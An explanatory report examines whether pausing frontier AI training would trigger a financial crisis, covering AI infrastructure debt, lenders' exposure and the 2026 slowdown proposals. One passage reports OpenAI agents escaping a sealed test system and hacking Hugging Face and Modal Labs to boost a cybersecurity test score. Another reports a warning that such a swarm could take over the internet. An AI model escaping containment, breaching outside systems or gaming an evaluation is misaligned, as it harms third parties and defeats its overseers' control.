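# The "too big to pause" argument: would halting frontier AI development cause a financial crisis?

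## What is the "too big to pause" argument, and who makes it?

The "too big to pause" argument holds that so many lenders and investors now depend on AI's continued growth that halting the development of more capable models would set off a financial crisis. AI companies are spending trillions of dollars on data centres, chips and electricity, and they are borrowing heavily to do it. The argument comes up mainly as an objection to slowing AI down for the sake of safety. The idea of a slowdown belonged mostly to academics and outside critics until 2026, when some AI companies took it up.

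In a pause, frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) would deliberately stop or sharply slow the training of more capable models. They would continue inference, which means running finished models for users, so ChatGPT and Claude would still answer questions and customers would still pay for them. The distinction between training and inference matters because it is easy to argue as though a pause would shut down the industry.

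### The premises and the two conclusions

Set out as steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Companies have committed very large sums to AI infrastructure.
2. They borrowed much of the money, and the people and institutions who stand to lose it are all over the economy.
3. The borrowers can repay only if frontier development continues.
4. A pause would therefore cause losses.
5. Those losses would exceed what the financial system can absorb.

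People draw two conclusions from this and tend to treat them as one. The first is a forecast that a pause would cause a financial crisis. The second is that labs and governments therefore won't pause, or shouldn't.

A person can accept the forecast of a crash and reject the rest of the argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone with that estimate could expect a crash and still want the pause. The claim that governments won't pause is also different from the claim that they shouldn't, since a government might be too frightened of a crash to pause even when pausing was the right decision.

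The size of the commitments proves little without the argument's later premises. If a company spends its own profits on a useless data centre, the loss falls mostly on that company. The premise most particular to AI is that loans can be repaid only if frontier development continues. If a data centre can cover its loan by running today's models for paying customers, its lenders may not need a better model next year. The final premise is needed to get from investors' losses to a financial crisis, since a pause could cost investors a fortune without causing the banking system to seize up.

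### How a loss spreads

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The big spenders include hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are very large technology companies that build and rent out computing capacity, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. Neoclouds are newer and usually heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave. Many of these companies also sign purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity or equipment in future. Accountants do not count these commitments as debt, even though the buyer has promised to pay.

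Some of the borrowing is from banks and the public bond market, and some is private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers. A borrower may also set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single asset, such as a data centre, and borrows against it. Arrangements like these make it hard for outsiders to see who owes what to whom.

Who bears a loss depends on whether the money came from shareholders or lenders. In an invented example, a data centre costs $100 million, and its owners raise all of it by selling shares. If its value then drops to $60 million, the shareholders are $40 million poorer, but they don't owe anyone money, and no one else has to cover the loss.

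Suppose instead that the owners put in $10 million and borrowed the other $90 million from a private credit fund. The extent to which borrowed money pays for an asset is called leverage. The same fall in value wipes out the owners' $10 million and leaves the fund $30 million short. Suppose also that the fund had only $10 million from its own investors and had borrowed the other $80 million from a bank. Those investors lose everything, and the bank gets back $60 million of its $80 million. The total loss is still $40 million, but the bank bears half of it, even though it may never have meant to bet on AI. That loss leaves the bank with less room to lend to a bakery or a house buyer.

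Debt also has to be repaid on a fixed date, whereas a shareholder can hold a fallen share for years in the hope that it recovers. If lenders refuse to renew a loan when it comes due, the borrower may have to sell its data centre while many others are selling theirs. The sale then pushes prices down further and puts other lenders at risk of losses.

Share losses do reach the wider economy, but more slowly, as people who feel poorer spend less. In a briefing on AI for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, the economist Josh Bivens gives the standard estimate as about two cents less spending for each dollar of stock market wealth lost. The effect is at least twice as large for housing wealth, and perhaps three times as large. Housing made up half of the wealth that disappeared in the 2008 crisis, which is part of why that crash did so much damage. Bivens also doubts that the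 AI boom's financing is as fragile as the housing bubble's was.

The full argument predicts a systemic financial crisis, which is different from a fall in share prices or a recession. Share prices can fall a long way while the economy keeps growing. A recession is a broad decline in output and jobs, and it can happen without any bank closing. In a systemic financial crisis, lenders' losses, or runs by the people who fund those lenders, stop credit from reaching the wider economy. Whether losses cause such a crisis depends on loss absorption, the ability of shareholders, funds and banks to bear losses without failing or cutting off credit.

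### "Too big to fail" and "too big to pause"

The phrase plays on "too big to fail", a term used in 2008 for banks so central to the economy that governments felt forced to rescue them. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer recounts how US policymakers feared that doing nothing would wreck the economy, so they rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, then the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then the insurer AIG, and eventually Wall Street as a whole.

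In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*. He was concerned that when so much investment sits in one sector, that sector's troubles can become everyone's. His question was about a bust and did not address a pause in AI development.

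A pause differs from a bust because someone chooses to start it. A bank failure is involuntary, often happens within days and can't be reversed, and officials deal with it after it has started. Whoever orders a pause can choose its date, its length and which kinds of training it covers. They can also warn lenders and arrange emergency credit before announcing it, and call it off if things go badly.

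That control is limited, because investors would start selling on the first credible rumour, quite possibly before anyone had arranged anything, and calling off the pause would not undo defaults that had already happened. Still, officials would at least know that a planned pause was coming, whereas the comparison with 2008 suggests they would be caught by surprise.

"Too big to fail" is a case for the government to step in and spend public money, whereas "too big to pause" is a case for it to stay out and for the labs to keep going. However, a mandatory pause might lead to demands for a bailout that an ordinary bust would not justify. Scherer observes that companies seeking a rescue usually plead both importance (they are too big, and their collapse will spread) and worthiness, typically that they are financially sound or the innocent victims of an outside shock. An AI company that had borrowed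 for a data centre would have a fairly good claim to be such a victim if a government then forbade the training runs it was built for.

Scherer rejects the bailout case entirely, arguing that the collapse of technology firms would be much less likely than the collapse of banks to spread damage through the financial system. This reasoning also counts against the "too big to pause" argument.

### Who makes the argument

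Nobody prominent appears to have used the exact words "too big to pause". The argument combines claims that different people have made for different purposes. The person who comes closest to making it is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026.

On 24 November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that AI-related investment made up half of GDP growth, and added: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Earlier that month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry, so some readers thought Sacks was building a case for a bailout. He replied the next day that he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To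 AI Bailouts* (2025), and said he did not think one was needed.

Sacks went further on 3 May 2026, when he posted that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75%. Bove (2026) quotes the post in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* and adds that Sacks had been making the same case in private. At a meeting with technology leaders and lawmakers towards the end of his time as AI czar, he attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

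Sacks's two posts are the closest any prominent figure has come to making the argument, but they leave out its financial half. He wrote about growth and recession and didn't mention lenders, banks or defaults. His statement that no bailout was needed also seems to conflict with the premise that losses would overwhelm the financial system, although he may only have meant that he saw no reversal coming.

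In late July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* repeated the economic objection. It stated, without attributing the claims to anyone, that the AI buildout is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth depends on those shares. By themselves, the figures on shares support a forecast of falling share prices and tighter household budgets, but they don't show how much credit is at risk.

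The argument's claims about debt come from writers who worry about an AI bust and don't discuss a pause. Scherer writes that AI companies are taking on massive debts, that their revenues would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to repay them, and that much of the lending is in the shadow banking sector (lenders outside the regulated banks), where it is hard to see. Stanciuc adds that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers invest in one another through circular deals, so one company's trouble can hurt the rest. Combining these claims with Sacks's warning about stopping gives something like the five premises. But Sacks leaves out the debt, and Scherer, whose material on it is the best, denies the contagion.

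Refuting the assembled argument therefore does not refute Sacks's claim. He says a pause would risk a recession, which is a weaker claim than that it would cause a financial crisis, and much easier to defend.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejects a pause, but for a different reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His argument is about rivalry between states, and its strength doesn't depend on whether American data centres were built with cash or debt.

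### The calls of 2026

The argument has practical importance because the labs, which have the power to pause, raised the possibility three times between June and September 2026. They asked for different things each time.

On 4 June Anthropic published a report on how much of its own work AI now does. As of May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Taken far enough, the company wrote, the trend leads to recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. It therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in a passage that the Internet Governance Project (2026)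 quotes in the course of disagreeing with it. (The group disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.)

Anthropic wanted the option to pause, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industrywide pause, and many readers will have come away with that version. Anthropic had in mind a global coordination mechanism modelled on arms-control agreements, though Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found it short on specifics. Anthropic also warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported. Nolan points out that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the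 time. This is weak evidence, but its managers evidently did not think that talk of a pause would wreck the sale.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test system and got onto the internet. Axios reported that the agents hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Axios later described this as a pause in parts of frontier development.

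A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs launched a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and passed 1,200 within about a day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for preparation, not a change of speed now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies.

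The signatories also said that "intense competitive pressure" stops a lab from slowing down by itself. They were the people best placed to complain that their companies could not afford a slowdown, but they did not, and their statement contains nothing about debt, lenders or investors. They may have thought money too delicate a subject for a public letter, or may have seen competition as the harder problem.

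The September call went furthest. On the 12th Amodei published an essay whose title was also its demand. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly building AI, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might, within six to twelve months, be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

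- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did. Amodei compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
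- Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Technology shares fell on the Monday, as CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported.

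Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two, and thought the labs could keep their commercial advantage if the slowdown was coordinated. Whether this would count as a pause depends on how tight the limits are. It is milder than the complete stop Sacks had in mind in May, and a lender who would panic at a halt might not worry about a model that arrives eight months late. The estimated cost of a full halt is therefore an upper bound on the cost of Amodei's proposal, which might be much lower.

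Sacks's reply is hard to square with his earlier posts. He asked why AI companies needed government permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He also told reporters that safety was up to the developers and that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He did not repeat his claim that slowing AI would stop the economy. Someone who believed that the financial system could not survive a pause would be unlikely to invite the labs to start one, though Sacks may have thought that the labs were bluffing, or that one company slowing down is very different from stopping progress in AI.

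## How much has been committed to AI infrastructure, and who has financed it?

The first two premises of the argument are that companies have committed very large sums to AI infrastructure and borrowed much of the money. Both are broadly true, but the published figures range from about $300 billion to more than $5 trillion. These figures measure different things, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

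AI infrastructure spending goes to data centres, power infrastructure, cooling systems, network equipment and specialised chips, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Columbia Business School puts the cost of a single state-of-the-art AI campus at more than $8 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at the school, estimates that investment could average about 2.8% of GDP while the buildout lasts, a larger share than the American railway boom reached at its peak.

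### Five kinds of figure

The five big hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made about $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article in which Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, summarises his research. Because that money has already been spent, a pause could change only the value of the assets it bought.

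Hepp cites expectations that yearly capital expenditure will roughly double in 2026, which would bring it to about $760 billion. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave a Senate committee similar numbers in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. She said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Companies can still cut what they plan to spend next year, so a forecast of capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much money is at risk.

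In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first close look at borrowing for data centres. It estimated that borrowers still owed more than $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to "advanced computing", which roughly means AI infrastructure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). That figure excludes private loans, which the Fed says make the full total hard to measure.

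Future commitments are larger than the debt. The Fed found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They also had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The Fed did not discount payments due in later years, so rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, even though a company earning 6% interest could cover it by setting aside about $11.5 billion today. The Fed cautions that the commitments are not directly comparable with debt.

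Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value (the total price of their shares) between June and mid-November 2026, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). The fall hurt shareholders but did not change how much the companies owed their lenders.

### One data centre, counted three times

OpenAI has a $300 billion deal to buy computing from Oracle, one of several contracts that Myers West listed for the committee. In an example where everything except this deal is invented, one data centre will supply a tenth of the computing.

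OpenAI owes Oracle $30 billion over the life of their contract, and that sum appears in any tally of what AI labs have promised to spend. Oracle reports the same $30 billion as backlog, meaning sales it has signed but not yet delivered. Oracle rents the data centre from a developer, who spent $10 billion on it and borrowed $9 billion of that on the strength of Oracle's lease. That $9 billion appears in any tally of data-centre debt.

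OpenAI's commitment, Oracle's backlog and the developer's loan add up to $69 billion for a building that cost $10 billion, because they count the same stream of money more than once. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle uses part of the payment for rent, and the developer uses the rent to repay the lender. Most of the rest of Oracle's $30 billion would go on chips, electricity and staff, and Oracle would avoid some of that spending if the contract ended early. Including Oracle's lease as well would count the data centre a fourth time.

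The links between the three still matter, because if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose a customer and still owe the rent. The lender is protected from most kinds of trouble, since it would lose money only if Oracle defaulted too and the building then sold for less than the loan.

Lenders rely heavily on these contracts, which Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, describes as "quasi-credit". A long contract makes a supplier more valuable, which lets it borrow more to build more infrastructure. But if investors begin to doubt that customers will honour their contracts, suppliers may find it harder to borrow, even before anyone has missed a payment.

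### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

In its report of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The total includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

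The $4 trillion is what the hyperscalers might have to pay others, not what banks and investors stand to lose. It isn't an estimate of the hyperscalers' own losses either, because they get buildings, chips and computing capacity in return for most of what they have promised to pay, and a guarantee costs them nothing unless somebody else defaults.

Alphabet, for example, guarantees other firms' data-centre leases. At the end of September 2026 it was backing $48.0 billion of these leases, up from $16.9 billion in December, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to its quarterly filing (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space. It would lose the full $48.0 billion only if every tenant defaulted and every data centre turned out to be useless.

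The Fed's figures mostly describe the same obligations, so adding its total to the Bank's would count most of them twice. Five companies are on both lists, with Broadcom and Nvidia only on the Fed's and SpaceX only on the Bank's. The Fed's seven companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their own books by the middle of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The timing is uncertain, because Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that he expected them to pass that mark by the end of the year. Adding the $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts again gives about $4 trillion.

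The Bank of England was concerned about how financial trouble might spread, as well as about the size of the total. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

### How much is borrowed?

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything out of the cash their businesses generated. They issued an average of about $28 billion of corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, by Hepp's count, then about $120 billion in 2025. By the middle of 2026 they had passed the 2025 total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion for the full year, or about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default).

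The Fed puts AI's share of the investment-grade market much higher, at about 31% in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The two percentages differ because the Bank compares only the hyperscalers' bonds with investment-grade issuance worldwide. The Fed also counts bonds from other AI-related borrowers, and it uses a smaller market that leaves out banks and other financial companies.

Estimates of total borrowing in 2026 differ for similar reasons, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. The highest is a forecast of more than $800 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

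| Borrowing in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $228–296 billion | Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| More than $305 billion | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, as the Bank of England defines them |
| About $368 billion | Investment-grade bonds related to AI |
| $599 billion | One market estimate of all AI-related debt issued |
| More than $680 billion by October | The Fed's count of public deals and of private securities sold to large institutions, without the most private placements |
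| More than $800 billion | A forecast of AI-linked borrowing for the whole year |

If the hyperscalers spent all of the $305 billion on infrastructure, bonds would pay for about 40% of their $760 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and cash from their businesses would pay for most of the rest. The same calculation for 2025 gives a little under a third from bonds. The true shares are probably lower, since companies also issue bonds to replace old ones, pay shareholders or build up cash. Hepp writes that capital spending is only now on course to overtake the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. They could therefore still pay for most of it themselves if they had to.

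That estimate leaves out the developers and neoclouds, who borrow much more heavily and whose buildings mostly don't count as hyperscalers' capital expenditure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure spending across the industry could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half to come from outside investors, mostly as debt. According to Myers West, Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and cover about half of it with cash they generate themselves. Both forecasts date from late 2025, before the surge in borrowing of 2026, so the outside share may now be a little more than half. Still, companies are funding about half of the buildout with their own cash, so lenders can't lose that money.

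### Who holds the debt

Hepp divides the existing debt into about $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of loans to particular data-centre projects, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of securitised debt and $35 billion of loans secured on chips. These add up to roughly $1.07 trillion. The total is close to the Fed's $1.1 trillion, but this is partly a coincidence, since Hepp includes private loans and the Fed does not.

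Bond funds hold much of the safest debt. They own the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds along with insurers, pension funds and other institutions, but Hepp's 2026 figure isn't broken down by type of owner. It also excludes the riskier bonds of developers and neoclouds. Funds that specialise in high-yield debt (bonds that pay more because the borrower is more likely to default) hold some of those.

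Some individual holdings are public, and they vary widely in size. Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one in April 2026. According to Schmedders, it had sold about half of each by late October, which moved the risk to other investors without reducing it. Fidelity's convertible securities fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million in August 2026, a little over 1.6% of its portfolio, so the fund would survive even if CoreWeave repaid nothing.

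In the latest figure for banks, from a report based on information up to 28 October 2026, the Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure. The total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved in financing AI. It excludes smaller US banks and foreign banks. The measure is also very broad and mixes different levels of risk, since a loan to a technology giant with a large, profitable business outside AI is much safer than a loan to a neocloud.

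The Chicago Fed made a narrower count, covering large banks' business loans to AI software and infrastructure companies. In late 2025, the banks had promised about $450 billion, of which borrowers had drawn $150 billion. This count is a year older than the $1 trillion figure and leaves out property loans, so comparing the two doesn't show how much banks' exposure grew. The undrawn $300 billion could matter in a crisis, because companies that fear losing access to credit often draw all they can, which would leave banks lending more to their weakest customers during the crisis.

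Nobody has a reliable total for private credit funds. Hepp presents the $200 billion as an estimate rather than an observed figure, and it excludes more than $500 billion that private lenders had lent to software companies by the end of 2025. Private credit funds also lend to neoclouds against their chips, but Hepp counts chip-backed loans separately, in the $35 billion. Funds run by the large investment firms Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle provided part of one such loan, a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave. The Fed also lists business development companies, which are American funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses, among the holders of riskier AI debt. Many of these funds sell shares to ordinary savers.

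Insurers hold assets in several of these categories. Some own hyperscaler bonds, which are among the safest corporate debt. Life insurers also own some of the riskier data-centre debt, according to the Fed. Hepp expects the riskiest holdings to be at insurers owned by private equity firms, and thinks that traditional insurers mostly have stronger claims on the assets. The only broad figure that covers insurers is the $520 billion, but their share of it is unknown, and the total leaves out everything they own through private loans and funds.

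Pension funds' exposure is just as hard to measure. They too hold part of the $520 billion, and they are among the main investors in private credit funds. A few lend directly, as the Canadian pension manager CDPQ did when it joined the CoreWeave loan. Hepp points out that one institution might own a hyperscaler's shares, a stake in a data-centre fund and a stake in a fund that lends to neoclouds. It would classify these as equities, infrastructure and private credit, and might consider itself diversified, but all three depend on demand for AI.

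The last group buys securitised debt, which a company creates by pooling assets that produce regular payments, such as data-centre leases, and selling investors claims on those payments. Hepp's $60 billion covers infrastructure and other asset-backed securities. His $35 billion for chip-backed loans covers what specialist computing providers have borrowed against their chips and other assets. Neither figure includes guarantees or loans from chipmakers, which he says no one can measure reliably. Chips are risky collateral because faster ones replace them every two or three years and nobody knows what a used one will sell for.

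Investors who finance the same chips can face different risks. In a June 2026 deal, Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle that raised about $35 billion, bought chips and leased them to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and economics, the debt has three slices. Investors in the two safest slices, worth $6 billion and $24 billion, are repaid before investors in the last slice, worth $4.5 billion, who earn 8.5% interest for taking more risk. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover shortfalls on the safer slices up to a reported $29 billion.

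If Anthropic stopped paying immediately and the chips sold for $10 billion (an invented price), that money would go to investors in the safer slices. Broadcom would owe them the missing $20 billion, and investors in the last slice would get nothing. Investors in the safer slices are therefore relying on Broadcom. Broadcom's own business depends on selling AI chips, so Hepp argues that its guarantee would be weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. He compares Broadcom to the firms that insured complex bonds before 2008.

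### How banks lend to the funds that lend to AI

Banks also finance AI indirectly by lending to private credit funds, which borrow to increase their investors' returns. Those investors take losses first, so a bank's loan to a fund is usually much safer than the loans the fund makes.

Suppose a fund raises $50 million from pension funds, borrows $50 million from a bank, and lends the $100 million to data-centre developers. If the loans turn out to be worth only $70 million, the pension funds lose $30 million and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than half their value.

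The bank would probably act long before that. Its contract might limit the fund's borrowing to half the value of the fund's loans. When that value fell to $70 million, the limit would fall to $35 million, and the fund would have to repay the bank $15 million. It might sell some loans or stop making new ones. A dentist who had hoped to borrow from the fund to expand his practice might then be unable to, even though the bank had lost no money.

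A bank can therefore be exposed to the same data centre through several loans. It may have lent to the developer, to a private credit fund that also lent to the developer, to the utility that supplies the power, and to the technology company that rents the building. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion already includes lending to private credit vehicles, so adding Hepp's $200 billion would count some of the same money twice. Bank lending through private credit funds may be a fairly small part of the Fed's total. If the funds had borrowed half of the $200 billion from banks, which is purely a guess, that would be $100 billion, or about a tenth of the total.

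### Hyperion: who loses if Meta leaves?

Meta is building Hyperion, a huge data-centre complex in northeastern Louisiana. The company could have borrowed the money for the project itself, but it chose a more complicated arrangement.

The project belongs to a joint venture owned 20% by Meta and 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet raised roughly $27 billion of debt. Schmedders, drawing on Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, says this was around 90% of the project's value, which implies the owners had about $3 billion of their own money at stake.

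Pimco bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, or about two-thirds. Their price soon rose from $100 to $110, and Pimco made about $2 billion, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Beignet had apparently offered more interest than it needed to. It sold the bonds only to large institutions, under rules that don't require it to file annual financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. This is partly why outsiders find such deals hard to follow.

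Meta is developing the site and bears the cost of any delays or overruns. It is also the only tenant, with five consecutive four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049, and its rent is supposed to repay the bondholders. The project is expected to have $1.12 available for every $1 due on the debt, so it could not pay in full if its income fell by more than about 11%. Schmedders calls this margin wafer-thin. It would be alarming in an apartment block with hundreds of tenants, but here repayment depends almost entirely on one very large company paying its rent.

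Meta can leave when a lease comes up for renewal, which happens every four years starting in 2033. If it left, the data centre would go up for sale. Meta has given a residual value guarantee, which means it would have to make up the difference if the sale brought in less than an agreed minimum.

Suppose that Meta left in 2033, when the project still owed $24 billion, and that the data centre sold for $15 billion. (Both amounts are invented, and so are the minimums that follow.)

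- If the guaranteed minimum were $24 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion and the bondholders would get all their money back. The owners would lose their stakes, which means mostly the investors in Blue Owl's funds.
- If the guaranteed minimum were only $20 billion, Meta would pay $5 billion and the bondholders would lose $4 billion.
- If Meta were unable to pay at all, the bondholders would lose $9 billion.

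The bondholders are thus relying mostly on Meta for repayment. Meta keeps the $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet and can leave early if it no longer needs the space. Columbia Business School says such arrangements also help technology firms look like software companies that own few assets, which supports their share prices.

### Different deals, the same few customers

Schmedders, a finance professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argues that the variety of these arrangements has misled investors. They own shares, bonds, private loans and stakes in data centres, with different legal structures and managers, but a handful of technology giants are supposed to provide the money for most of these investments.

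His best example is a second Meta project, in El Paso, Texas. Meta again owns 20%, funds run by BlackRock own the rest, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative, the outlook for the bonds behind Hyperion and El Paso became negative too. An investor who had bought both to spread their risk was still exposed to Meta through each one.

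CoreWeave has a similar problem. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, and one of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract supporting it. CoreWeave would need to keep those customers or find new ones to finish repaying the loan. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, a deal that Hepp values at $6.3 billion. But this replaces some of CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Nvidia, whose sales would also fall if demand for AI computing fell.

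Schmedders adds that investors could get hurt even if no major customer defaults. If these customers only cut their spending plans, investors might mark down many holdings at once, and lenders might become reluctant to finance new projects or refinance old ones. This seems right as far as it goes, but his examples show lower valuations and thin margins, and a negative outlook is only a warning that a downgrade may follow. Relying on a few customers is also less dangerous when they are among the most profitable companies in the world, and a lender would much prefer Meta as its only tenant to a hundred AI start-ups.

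A pause would still be a hard test for these investors, because it would affect every frontier lab at once. Spreading money across data centres for Meta, Oracle and Microsoft protects an investor if one of the three is badly run, but much less if an order applies to the whole industry. Investors' losses would depend partly on where each customer's money comes from. Meta, for example, can pay the rent on Hyperion out of its advertising revenue.

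## Does it matter that the labs themselves have little debt?

An obvious objection to the "too big to pause" argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs that would carry out a pause, have raised most of their money by selling shares rather than borrowing. If a pause wiped half a trillion dollars off Anthropic's value, its shareholders would bear the loss, and few banks or bond funds would lose money directly.

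Those who think it matters reply that both labs have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing, and that other companies have borrowed against those promises. A lab with no debt can therefore still cause another company to default.

### How much money the labs have

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reviews Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. He found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

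In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. Nearly all of the money probably went to the company, because existing shareholders planned to sell fewer than 24 million of the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. If they kept to that plan, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees and would have around $210 billion in all, minus whatever it has spent since the summer.

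Anthropic also comes close to covering its costs. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Mowshowitz reads an $80 billion loss earlier in the year as mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on paper rose with the value of its shares. Cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

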